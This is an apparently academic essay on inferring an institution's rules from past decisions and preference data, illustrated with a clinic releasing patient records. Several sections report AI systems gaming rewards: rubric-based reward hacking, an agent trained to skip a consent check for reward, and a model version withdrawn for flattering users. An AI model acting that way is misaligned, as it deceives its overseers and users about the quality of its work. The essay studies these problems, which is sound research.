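The stated reason matters as much as the outcome. If the supervisor had cited both the emergency and the fact that the hospital treats the patient, the desk would be free to refuse the first request in the table. Her decision would also constrain the desk less if she had given no reason. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes a model, also due to Horty, that uses only outcomes. In that model, a precedent is binding only if the new case has every fact that supported the earlier outcome and no additional fact against it. The hospital in the first request does not treat the patient, so the precedent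 would not apply. Most access logs and preference pairs contain no reasons, so anyone inferring priorities from them can usually rely only on this weaker constraint.

Sometimes the reason is clear anyway. In the clinic's conflict between drafts, only one principle favours A. If the staff choose A, they have ranked naming a contact above plain words and brevity combined, and so above each alone. Precedents can also express more complex priorities. The staff might prefer a named contact to plain words alone or brevity alone, but not to both together. A priority order can't represent that, because two lower principles can't together outweigh a higher one. A majority vote can't either, because it would tie whenever one principle opposed another.

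Real decisions sometimes contradict one another. Horty's original definition assumes a consistent record, and applying it unchanged to an inconsistent one would rule out every further decision. *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) works out a remedy that Horty had suggested, under which a new decision must not add a contradiction to those already in the record. If one supervisor has ranked emergencies above written refusals and another has done the opposite, the desk may follow either of them when the decision depends only on those two facts, but it is still bound by the other rankings.

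Canavotto proves that this always leaves at least one permitted decision, and that the record can never require the desk both to release and to refuse. Her method also makes the check practical. A direct check would compare about a million pairs of reasons if each side had ten possible facts, while her method needs at most 300 comparisons for 100 past releases and 100 past refusals.

The model has limits as a way of learning what the staff want. The first decision on a conflict binds everyone else, even if it was hasty, until someone with the authority overrules it. Someone must also first identify the relevant facts and which side each one favours, much as the logic learners needed suitable predicates.

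### Keeping the cases beside the rule

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) gives reasons to keep past cases even after the priorities extracted from them have been added to the written rule. Caputo observes that the principles in current AI constitutions all have the same rank, and proposes higher-order principles for resolving conflicts between them. In law, for example, political decisions should mainly respect majority opinion, except where serious constitutional rights are at stake. But higher-order principles are also written in ordinary language, so people can disagree about which rights count as serious. Caputo therefore suggests that people who choose a principle should also decide sample cases to show what they mean by it.

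People can also agree about a case when they disagree about principles. One supervisor may care most about privacy and another about safety, yet both may release an unconscious patient's record to the hospital treating him. If the clinic keeps a record of that decision, it has a precedent both supervisors accept, which neither one's general principle could provide. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes an "AI Court" that would maintain a public collection of such cases for language models.

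*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested whether past cases help people reproduce a group's decisions. The participants were 35 members of three Reddit communities, who judged whether moderators should remove a comment, and 60 people from a survey platform, who rated how toxic a post was. In one condition, participants had the existing written guidelines. In the other, they saw the 15 most similar past cases and marked those they considered precedents. The outcomes of the marked cases then determined the decision.

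Decisions based on cases were significantly more accurate in four of the five groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. When language models did the same tasks, the gains in those groups were 20.8 to 32.9 points. In the fifth group, a forum about personal disputes, neither people nor models did significantly better with binding cases. Chen and Zhang suggest that the forum's tolerance of ambiguous comments may explain this.

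After reading the cases, participants in the second condition also gave their own final answer, which did not have to follow the cases they had marked. In the four groups where binding cases had helped, these free answers were not significantly better than answers based on the guidelines. The improvement apparently came from requiring people to follow the cases rather than just showing them the cases.

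The comparison is somewhat biased against written rules. The past cases came from the same datasets as the decisions participants had to reproduce, while the guidelines may never have described what moderators actually did. The experiment is good evidence that cases contain information missing from the guidelines, but it does not show whether cases would work better than a rule carefully inferred from them.

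Looking up similar cases also risks applying an earlier decision that doesn't fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes precedent, where a later case is the same as an earlier one in the relevant respects, from analogy, where it is only similar. Chen and Zhang's system searches for cases with similar wording, which at first yields only analogies, so somebody still has to check whether the earlier decision applies. For example, two requests to the clinic may be almost identical except that one patient consented and the other didn't.

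Old cases are also useful when the clinic amends its rule. On a common view of precedent, a later court may narrow an earlier rule by adding a condition, but the narrowed rule must still give the original result in the cases that relied on the earlier one. Similarly, before the clinic's manager adds an exception, she can apply the new version to past requests and look at every decision that changes. To do this, the clinic must store not only the written rule but also details of past requests, which are themselves confidential.

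### Blocking, flagging and training

Once the clinic can turn its rule into decisions, it can enforce the rule by blocking an act before it happens, flagging it afterwards, or scoring a model's outputs during training.

Blocking demands the most precision. The executor has to decide on every request before the record leaves the desk, using only the facts available by then. Reddit communities already use AutoModerator, a program that carries out moderation rules written as code. Even an accurate check can block many legitimate acts if breaches are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests would break the clinic's rule, and software correctly classifies 95% of both breaches and legitimate requests. It stops 95 of the 100 breaches but also 495 of the 9,900 legitimate requests, so about five in six of the requests it blocks are legitimate, and some of those could be emergencies.

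If the software flags releases afterwards instead, the same errors give a supervisor 590 cases to review, but doctors still get the records they need. The rule can be vaguer because the supervisor makes the final judgment. But she can't undo a wrongful release, so flagging suits mistakes that the clinic can correct or at least learn from. The software could also request a review when executors disagree. If the results for the clinic's drafts matched those for the pairs in the ICAI+ experiments, about 22 in every 100 drafts would go to a person.

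In training, the rule's verdicts become part of the reward that a model learns to maximise. Individual scores don't have to be reliable, because random errors largely cancel out over many examples. Consistent errors don't, so if the annotator tends to mistake length for care, the model will learn to write long letters. The scores must also distinguish better outputs from worse ones, so a rule that only forbids a few things gives little guidance on outputs that avoid them.

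Training also brings back the problem of combining principles, since an agent has a task to do as well as rules to follow. Alcaraz describes two solutions. AJAR combines the agent's task reward and the verdict on its conduct into one number, while Norm-Guided Reinforcement Learning gives compliance priority. Suppose an agent at the clinic earns three points for a quick release and loses one for failing to check consent. If its trainers add the points together, it will learn to skip the check whenever that makes a quick release possible. If compliance comes first, a quick release can't make up for skipping the check. With either method, agents trained under rules with exceptions may seek out the exceptions.

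Developers can look for unclear rules before they train a model on them. Clifford and colleagues suggest finding the pairs where the decision depends on the executor or the annotator, then having people revise the principles involved. Otherwise the model may learn one executor's way of resolving a conflict as though people had chosen it.

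## Accidental patterns that end up as rules

A program can reproduce almost all of an institution's decisions without learning some of the rules behind them. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, demonstrated this with a fictional welfare benefit that helps pensioners pay for visits to a spouse in hospital. A claimant must meet six conditions:

1. be of pensionable age (60 for women, 65 for men);
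2. have paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years;
3. be the patient's spouse;
4. not be absent from the UK;
5. have no more than £3,000 in capital;
6. live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient.

Bench-Capon wrote a program that generated 2,400 claims for a benefit, half of which met all six conditions for receiving it. Each claim contained 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. He trained three neural networks on these claims, and all three decided about 99% of new claims correctly. He then varied the claimant's age and sex while keeping the other five conditions satisfied. Two of the networks granted the benefit at any age, and the third set the age limit far too low. In a similar test, all three ignored the distance condition.

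The networks could ignore two conditions because most bad claims failed several at once. The program designed 200 of the 1,200 bad claims to fail each condition and filled in the other facts at random. Bench-Capon's calculation gives each of the other conditions an even chance of failing too. A network that has learned only four conditions rejects all 800 claims designed to fail one of those four. Of the 400 designed to fail one of the other two, only one in 16 meets all four learned conditions, so the network makes 25 mistakes in 2,400 claims, an accuracy of about 99%. The clinic's log could mislead a learner in the same way. If almost everyone who asked for a record without the patient's consent was also a stranger, a learner could reproduce the refusals without using consent.

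Bench-Capon then retrained the networks on bad claims that each failed exactly one condition. One network never got much above 80%, but the other two learned rough versions of both missing conditions. They applied the age limits 15 years too early, though with the correct five-year gap between women and men, and they put the distance limit at about 40 miles. They still scored about 99% on the original test, so the score did not reflect the improvement in their rules.

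In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software and added a version with 50,000 training cases. They also built a separate test for each of the two neglected conditions. The table shows the average accuracy of their simplest network over 50 runs.

| Training cases | Original test | Age condition | Distance condition |
|---|---|---|---|
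| 2,400, bad claims fail at least one condition | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000, bad claims fail at least one condition | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400, bad claims fail exactly one | 96.1% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000, bad claims fail exactly one | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

A network that grants every claim scores 50% on the distance test. Changing the training cases helped much more than adding to them. Training on 2,400 claims that each failed only one condition taught both conditions better than training on 50,000 of the original kind. But Bench-Capon could write the single-failure claims only because he already knew the conditions.

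Steging and colleagues found the same problem with real rules. They reduced the Dutch tort law on when a person must pay for damage to ten yes/no facts, which can combine in 1,024 ways. Networks trained on 500 cases scored 98% to 99% on the ordinary test. One condition for payment is that the harmful act can be imputed to the person. When only that condition was missing, the most complex network still predicted that the person must pay 87.5% of the time. Only 16 of the 1,024 combinations lack just this condition, so a network could ignore it and lose less than two points of accuracy.

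### Where accidental patterns come from

Learners also pick up patterns that predict the decisions but that nobody meant as rules. Some of these are coincidences. Bench-Capon trained a network in reverse, to produce the attributes of a typical successful claim, with 0.5 meaning that an attribute carried no information. Age scored 0.779, and an irrelevant attribute, "Noise 8", scored 0.776. Noise 8 and a second irrelevant attribute ranked above the claimant's sex, which does matter. With 52 irrelevant attributes, a few will probably correlate with the decisions by chance. Most such coincidences fade as cases accumulate, but a pattern persists if it has a lasting cause, such as treating doctors always using the clinic's paper form.

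The way people or programs produce examples can create lasting accidental patterns. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 percentage points. The annotators were probably not hostile to the subject, since 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the responses and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. The model that wrote them had instructions to express diverse values, which may be why it raised the subject so often. A learner could easily infer a rule against mentioning sustainability from the annotators' choices, then apply it where the subject is relevant, such as in a question about insulating a house.

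In an institution, the examples also depend on who applies. Bench-Capon suggests that people mostly claim a benefit when they have some chance of getting it, so real claims that are refused may tend to fail only one or two conditions, and narrowly. Such a record would be good for learning the conditions. But this assumes that claimants understand the conditions, which a learner who doesn't know the rules can't easily check.

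Uneven enforcement also creates accidental patterns, and a rule inferred from them describes what gets caught instead of what is forbidden. Suppose the clinic forbids staff to send test results to relatives, and clerks break this rule 100 times by telephone and 100 times by email. The supervisor sits near the telephones, so she overhears 60 calls but discovers only two emails. An observer who counts reprimands will probably infer a rule about telephones. An observer who also counts unpunished acts will make a worse mistake, because 98 emails without a reprimand look like strong evidence that email is allowed. Cranefield and colleagues' observer allows for unnoticed breaches, but it assumes that every kind of breach is equally likely to be noticed. If the clinic then enforces the inferred rule, the supervisor will watch the telephones even more closely, and the next record will seem to support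 the mistaken rule more strongly.

Reviewers' comments are uneven in a similar way. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) has a language model write rubrics that capture which problems expert reviewers comment on and why they raise one problem instead of another. This is a good way to learn the reviewers' priorities, but if they habitually let an error pass, a rubric that closely matches their comments will omit it too.

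Labellers' habits are harder to separate from their standards because the options they compare typically differ in many ways at once, as Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words*. The learner can also add its own biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on different base models favour different values, even when the researchers controlled for the source and amount of preference data. Studying the labels would not reveal such a bias.

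### Length, lists and refusals

Findeis and colleagues used Inverse Constitutional AI to look for habits of this kind. They took the 400 candidate principles from one of their larger experiments, picked out by hand the ones that looked like biases, and tested those on about 13,000 pairs. The table shows how often people chose the response each principle favours and, in brackets, the share of pairs to which the principle applied.

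| Principle (paraphrased): select the response that... | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| is too long | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) | 52.2% (80.4%) |
| repeats itself | 39.7% (12.8%) | 35.1% (3.0%) | too few pairs |
| uses a numbered list | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) | 73.4% (12.2%) |
| takes a firm position and ignores nuance | 57.1% (11.4%) | 49.1% (31.2%) | 58.6% (10.8%) |
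| puts neutrality ahead of information | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) | too few pairs |

In the first row, the annotator model was probably just picking the longer response, since it is unlikely that 97% of the pairs contained an overly long one. The row therefore doesn't show that people like padding. When the model did find redundant information, people usually chose the other response. "Prefer the longer response, unless it repeats itself" would fit both rows better than the principle about overly lengthy responses. The results for lists are stronger, but the 73.4% in AlpacaEval comes from only about 80 pairs.

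Later measurements show the same tastes. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) scores each trait by its agreement with people's choices beyond chance, multiplied by the share of pairs in which the two responses differ in that trait. In Chatbot Arena, structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16 and factual correctness 0.11. If verbosity differed in every pair, a score of 0.16 would mean people chose the more verbose response 58% of the time. Correctness may score lower partly because many pairs don't differ in it, or because the model that labels the traits can't always recognise an error.

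In another dataset, MultiPref, several annotators judged the same pairs. Verbosity scored 0.30 and 0.32 for two sets of expert labels, 0.37 for both sets of non-expert labels, and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. A developer who replaces expert annotators with a model may therefore get a stronger preference for length. The researchers use "encourages" to mean only that the choices in a dataset correlate with a trait, whether or not any annotator meant to reward it.

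A rubric can include length even when people have no overall preference about it. A language model that compares two responses will often mention their lengths, whichever response people chose. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) note in *PReMISE* that length can therefore distinguish the responses in many pairs, even though people choose the longer one only about half the time. Their method ranks criteria partly by how often they come up, then drops those that don't match people's choices often enough. This selection step raised the accuracy of judges using the rubrics from 65.0% to 68.6%.

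A pattern can depend heavily on the dataset it comes from. In Chatbot Arena, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request, the other often complied, and people overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it lowered the win rate by 14 points.

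The two groups had different tasks. Chatbot Arena's users write their own prompts and presumably want answers. Part of HH-RLHF consists of prompts written to elicit harmful responses, and annotators chose the less harmful response to each. Neither group's choices amount to a general rule about refusals. Developers often combine preference datasets, and combining these two would give the model contradictory lessons about when to refuse.

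### When a pattern becomes visible

Once an accidental pattern has been stated in words, a developer can try to remove it. Movva and colleagues tried this with the dislike of refusals. They took the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and trained a reward model on the altered data. Accuracy on the safety questions of the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Performance on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

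Guessing would score 25% on those safety questions, so the original labels had made the reward model much worse than chance. The altered labels corrected this, but the model was still wrong more than half the time. Some of the gain may come from an accidental pattern in the benchmark. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for superficial cues and found that apologetic refusals predicted the label in its safety section with perfect precision. A reward model that had only learned to favour apologies could do well there without recognising which requests are harmful.

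The same alteration changes how models rank. Chatbot Arena calculates Elo ratings from each model's wins and losses. With the labels swapped, the ratings of 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Part of the apparent difference in quality came from how readily the models refused.

Developers can also look for accidental preferences in a finished reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs that a reward model had scored and described six patterns that a language model could exploit, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. The researchers then used these descriptions to create more training data. Three reward models became less sensitive to superficial cues and largely kept their general ability.

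### When the pattern becomes the rule

An inferred principle can turn a mild tendency into a universal rule if nobody questions it before adopting it. People in Chatbot Arena chose the longer response in about 57% of pairs. A judge that follows the instruction "prefer the longer response" chooses it in all of them, and a model trained on that judge's labels learns to write at length even when a short answer would do. In three of six runs on AlpacaEval, the extracted constitutions included principles that favoured verbose or redundant responses. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a constitution can pass on harmful biases in this way. They count on readers to notice and edit bad principles, but a busy developer might not object to "prefer the more detailed answer".

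Developers have already released models with habits they didn't want. *Feedback Forensics* cites a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users excessively, and OpenAI models that kept mentioning goblins because of flawed personality training. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena was wordy and full of emojis.

A rule that leaves something out can also make a model worse when the model trains on it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained models beat the models they started from when judges used the rubric, but lost when similar judges compared the answers without it. Even in the closest of four main runs, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons without a rubric. Checking each criterion more strictly reduced the damage but could not prevent it, because the rubrics left out some of the ways an answer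 can be bad.

Roy and colleagues give an example of how such a gap arises. A judge told to reward answers that are "helpful, factual, and clear" may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return period when the shop allows 30 days. The researchers had a model write responses meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. These responses got high scores 46.4% of the time, and 36.0% of the time after the researchers revised the criteria. Because developers reuse general rubrics for many prompts, one flaw can affect a whole benchmark or training run.

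Removing a known pattern can strengthen another one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward that subtracted points for length. The average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as they intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was the cause. This is probably because hedging takes words, and a model trained to be brief drops the hedges first. Reward models also tend to score confident answers higher.

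Corrections can also overshoot. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that preferences for length, flattery and overconfidence persist in strong reward models, but that some models trained to have no length bias undervalue long responses. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that reduced the average correlation between reward and length across a set of prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the five corrected reward models scored shorter ones higher. None of 30 published works on such corrections reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without overshooting or moving the bias elsewhere.

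### Can an unintended pattern be part of the norm?

The clinic's staff don't care about paper forms, so the paper-form rule is a mistake. Other patterns are harder to dismiss. Suppose the staff prefer shorter letters only because the printer jams on the second page. Nobody meant this as a standard, and the staff might abandon it once they had a new printer. But after several years, patients may expect one-page letters, and a supervisor may send longer ones back. A norm is a rule that people expect one another to follow, so a pattern that began as an accident can become one if people would now object to a breach.

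Some apparent biases also have good reasons behind them. Findeis and colleagues suggest that people may favour a definitive stance because language models hedge too much. In that case, "prefer less hedging than these models offer" would be a sensible rule and "prefer answers without nuance" would be a bad one, even though both fit the choices. Similarly, longer answers often contain more useful information. Reddit users like jokes and informal language while HH-RLHF annotators dislike them, and neither preference is wrong for its setting.

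Lamparth and colleagues point out that preference data can't show which patterns belong to the norm, because an accidental feature can fit people's choices as well as a relevant one. Anyone who removes a feature as accidental is therefore making a judgment about what people ought to want, as well as about what they chose.

*BiasReducer* (2026) judges each response separately. It counts length as a fault only if the response is much longer than the request warrants, and confidence only if it exceeds the evidence. This is better than a general penalty because some questions need a long answer. But a language model decides what each request warrants, and the results from MultiPref suggest that such a model may itself favor long responses too much.

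One could instead defer to the annotators. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that annotators must interpret vague principles and decide which prevails when two conflict. If they repeatedly put helpfulness above another principle, they are ranking the two, even if the official list doesn't. On this view, some of what looks like bias is the part of the norm that the list omitted. Chatbot Arena users who voted against refusals might then have been acting on a considered priority, which Movva and colleagues overruled when they swapped the labels.

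They had a good reason to overrule it, because helping a user with a violent or illegal request may harm somebody who had no vote. The case for deferring to users is much stronger when the choice affects only them. Movva and colleagues made a similar distinction in a second experiment, adjusting a model's predictions to each annotator's preference for prose or lists but not personalizing political features. Learning this one preference from up to 16 of an annotator's conversations improved predictions slightly.

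Experts can be wrong too. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 rubrics that experts had written for two benchmarks. Ten gave more weight to requirements that a separate panel of experts considered less essential. To find out whether brevity belongs in the rule for letters, the clinic's manager can reasonably start with the senior clerk's answer, but she should also ask the other clerks and some of the patients who read the letters.

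## Testing whether an inferred rule is the one people followed

Fit is the share of decisions a rule reproduces, and faithfulness is whether the rule states what drove them. The clinic's paper-form rule reproduces all eight original decisions but guided none of them, so it has perfect fit and no faithfulness. A manager who wants to rely on an inferred rule needs to know its fit and faithfulness, and whether anyone outside the clinic could check her assessment of them.

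A faithful rule can also fit worse than an unfaithful one. If the clerks follow their own rule but misread one request in twenty, that rule reproduces only 95% of the log. A longer rule that nobody followed can reproduce all of it by listing every misread request as an exception.

Researchers often call a rule's fit its "faithfulness". In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) extract rules from language models that judge whether a prompt is harmful, and define faithfulness as agreement between the rules' decisions and the judge's. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) states the assumption behind such measures, that a faithful explanation should allow someone to reproduce the model's decision-making. Even if that is true, an explanation can allow this without being faithful, as the paper-form rule shows.

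Findeis and colleagues state that their principles correlate with the annotators' choices, but that they can't establish whether the annotators used them. Several constitutions may explain the same data equally well. Clifford and colleagues likewise report that different methods of discovering principles can produce lists with similar accuracy but substantially different content. If two such lists give different reasons for the same choices, their accuracy won't show which reasons are right.

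### Held-out cases, planted rules and repeated runs

The usual test of fit is reconstruction accuracy on held-out cases. Findeis and colleagues extracted constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others in their main AlpacaEval experiment. This test catches a method that has only memorised its examples. But the held-out cases come from the same record, so a method that relies on a pattern running through the whole record can still score well on them. Bench-Capon's networks scored 99% on new claims while ignoring a condition. An auditor learns more from cases collected where the pattern may not hold, such as a second branch of the clinic that has no paper forms.

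The auditor can test the method itself by writing a rule, generating decisions from it and checking whether the method recovers the rule, as Findeis and colleagues did with cats and dogs. For the clinic, she could simulate clerks who follow the staff's rule with occasional mistakes, keeping paper forms as common among good requests as they are in the real log. If the method returns the paper form instead of the staff's rule, she shouldn't trust what it finds in the real log either. She should also run it on shuffled decisions, which follow no rule, to see how many false rules it produces. Neither test shows whether the real clerks follow a rule that the method can express.

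Repeating the inference shows how much the resulting rule depends on chance. The auditor can leave out one case at a time, or change the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), and check whether she gets the same rule. At the clinic, if she leaves out the tenth case, the staff's rule no longer ranks above rival rules that use the paper form. Identifying the correct rule therefore depends on a single refusal, and she should look for more like it.

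With the original eight cases, the result is wrong, but it is stable. The paper form alone fits the other seven whichever case she leaves out. Another single condition, an emergency, also fits, but only when she leaves out case 1.

### A paired-case test for the clinic

To find out what drives a decision, somebody has to change one fact and leave the rest alone. At the clinic, the auditor could do it like this:

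1. Write pairs of requests about invented patients that differ in one fact, and note in advance what each candidate rule predicts.
2. Mix the requests in with ordinary ones, and assign them to clerks at random so that nobody sees both halves of a pair.
3. Repeat each kind of pair with different names and wording, because clerks make slips.
4. Count the pairs in which the decision changed, separately for each direction.

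| What stays the same | What changes | Staff's rule predicts | Paper-form rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating doctor, consent, no emergency | paper form → telephone | released both times | released → refused |
| Treating doctor, no emergency, paper form | consent → no consent | released → refused | released both times |
| Consent, no emergency, paper form | treating doctor → stranger | released → refused | released both times |
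| Stranger, no consent, telephone | no emergency → emergency | refused → released | refused both times |
| Treating doctor, emergency, paper form | consent → no consent | released both times | released both times |

Both rules predict the same decision for both cases in the last pair, so the pair can't distinguish the rules, but a change in the decision would refute both. The pair also shows why the auditor has to vary a fact in more than one setting. The other three facts can combine in eight ways, and under the staff's rule consent affects the decision in only two of them. If she varied consent only in emergencies, she would conclude that the clerks ignore it.

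Suppose she runs 20 pairs that differ in consent, with a treating doctor and no emergency. In 14, the clerks release the record with consent and refuse it without. In one they do the reverse, and in five the decision stays the same. If consent made no difference, each of the 15 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and 14 or more would go in the predicted direction only about one time in 2,000.

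A lack of change is harder to interpret. If 20 pairs that differ only in the paper form produce no change in the decision, the form probably has little influence. If it altered 15% of such decisions, all 20 pairs would show no change about 4% of the time. A smaller influence could easily go undetected.

The test has other limits. Clerks who suspect an audit may behave better than usual. A paper form also carries a signature, so a change in the decision might be due to the paper or to the signature. And the clerks being tested may not be the ones who made the decisions in the log.

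Preference data allows the same kind of test. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that their features causally affect people's choices. Their finding about sustainability may only reflect a dislike of irrelevant remarks. A researcher could test this with paired cases, writing each response with and without a remark on sustainability, for some prompts where it is relevant and others where it isn't. Because the remark also lengthens the response, she would need a third version with an equally long remark about something else.

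If a program makes the decisions, running thousands of such tests takes little effort. Gajcin and colleagues build one into their method. A language model proposes concepts that might explain a judge's decision, and a standard tool called LIME removes words to find which ones most affected the decision. Another model then discards any concept that those words don't support. In one example, a judge wrongly labeled as harmful a question about cutting the heads off fish. The explanation listed the cutting as the reason for the label and the cooking as a consideration against it.

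The method then merges these explanations into general rules, and checks that each general concept covers the specific ones it replaces. Without that check, the rules' agreement with one judge on one dataset fell from 88% to 5%. With it, the rules reproduced 71% to 98% of that judge's decisions across seven datasets, and 57% to 97% of another's. Some of the high scores mean little. For example, all the prompts in SimpleSafetyTests are harmful, so a rule that called everything harmful would probably do about as well. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the rules reproduced 74% of one judge's decisions and 60% of the other's.

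### Asking people for their reasons

Asking the people who made the decisions seems simpler. For part of the Community Alignment dataset, annotators wrote why they preferred a response, and Movva and colleagues used these explanations to check their features. For 5,000 pairs of responses, they had a language model judge whether the explanation matched any of the pair's four active features, the main ways the two responses differed. At least one feature matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% when they used four random inactive features instead.

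This is good evidence that the features describe differences people notice, but weaker evidence that those differences drove the choices. The responses barely differ in an inactive feature, so annotators have little reason to mention it. Someone who chose on impulse and then looked for a difference to write down would also tend to name an active feature. A harder test would compare active features that predict the choice with active features that don't.

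People may also be wrong about their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study in which 52 passers-by picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

In another study, students read a harrowing scene from a novel, but some read a version without a passage about a messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the shorter version predicted that the passage would have much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their responses using theories about what would plausibly cause them, and that these explanations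 are correct when the theories happen to be.

If so, a match between an inferred rule and a stated reason may only mean that both are plausible. A language model that proposes or names rules has learned the same theories from human writing. People are also least likely to mention influences that seem irrelevant, such as an item's position on a table, which are the accidental patterns an auditor most needs to find.

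More recent evidence is more favorable to self-reports. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights fitted to the choices. They had first checked that their fitting procedure could recover the weights used to simulate choices.

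The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Other participants, who saw all of one person's choices and earned a bonus for accuracy, reached only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The choosers therefore seem to have known something that observers couldn't easily infer from the choices. The choosers were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes, for instance whether they had considered only one. Between 35% and 47% got this completely right, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

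These results don't contradict the stocking study, because Morris and colleagues named the attributes and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. A clerk filling in a form with four boxes is in a similar position, but an annotator comparing two long answers isn't. Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits measured predicted it, so a manager can't easily tell which clerks to believe. She would do better to treat each stated reason as a candidate rule and test it with paired cases.

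### Asking experts to review the rules

Movva and colleagues also asked three outside machine-learning researchers to rate 47 features that significantly predicted people's choices. A feature was helpful if the researcher would explore it further to understand what people prefer, and interpretable if it was clear enough to recognise easily in a response. By median rating, 41 features were helpful and all 47 were interpretable. The interpretability ratings are encouraging for anyone who wants an enforceable rule, because other people have to be able to apply it.

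Neither question tests whether the feature caused the choices, and Movva and colleagues call the exercise a basic "sniff test". Reviewers are good at spotting absurd rules. The clinic's manager would reject the paper-form rule, but she might well accept "release to anyone who knows the patient's date of birth", even if the clerks never asked for one. Mixing in some plausible false rules would show how often reviewers accept them.

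### Do the rules help people predict decisions?

If a rule is useful as an explanation, reading it should help people predict new decisions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) calls this property simulatability and points out that it measures usefulness to the reader rather than internal faithfulness. Controlled studies have so far found modest benefits.

Gajcin and colleagues asked 18 coworkers to predict a judge's decisions on ten prompts, using rules extracted by either a new method or an older one. People with the new method's rules were right 60% of the time and people with the older method's rules 58%, which is not a significant difference. Participants rated the new rules as more useful, however (p = 0.04). With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten points. It also had no group without rules, so it can't show whether either set helped.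 The prompts came from XSTest, where the rules themselves reproduced only 60% to 74% of decisions, so even someone who applied them perfectly couldn't have expected to do much better.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested heatmaps instead of written rules in a larger experiment. Its 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would sort wavy lines into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained an added peak or an added valley, which was hard to spot without help. A heatmap highlighted that stretch, but for some groups the researchers shifted the highlight so that it only partly overlapped the stretch. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted 20 more without feedback.

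| Overlap with the right place | Correct predictions | Named the true pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap, but the drop between 100% and 85% was too uncertain to interpret. Even with a perfect heatmap, many participants stayed near the 50% that guessing would give. Of the 23 who predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, only 12 named the true pattern, while nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some may have known the pattern but struggled to describe it. Still, an auditor who can predict the clerks' decisions shouldn't assume she understands them.

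Some researchers replace the human readers with language models, which is cheaper. In one condition of *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4.1 predicted a model's answers to varied questions before and after seeing that model's explanation. Its accuracy across all questions rose from 44.5% to 58.6%, mostly because it attempted 76% of them instead of 61%. On the questions it attempted, accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. Language models used this way also "can bypass explanations", according to the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. One that can already predict how models tend to answer may score well even when the explanation is useless.

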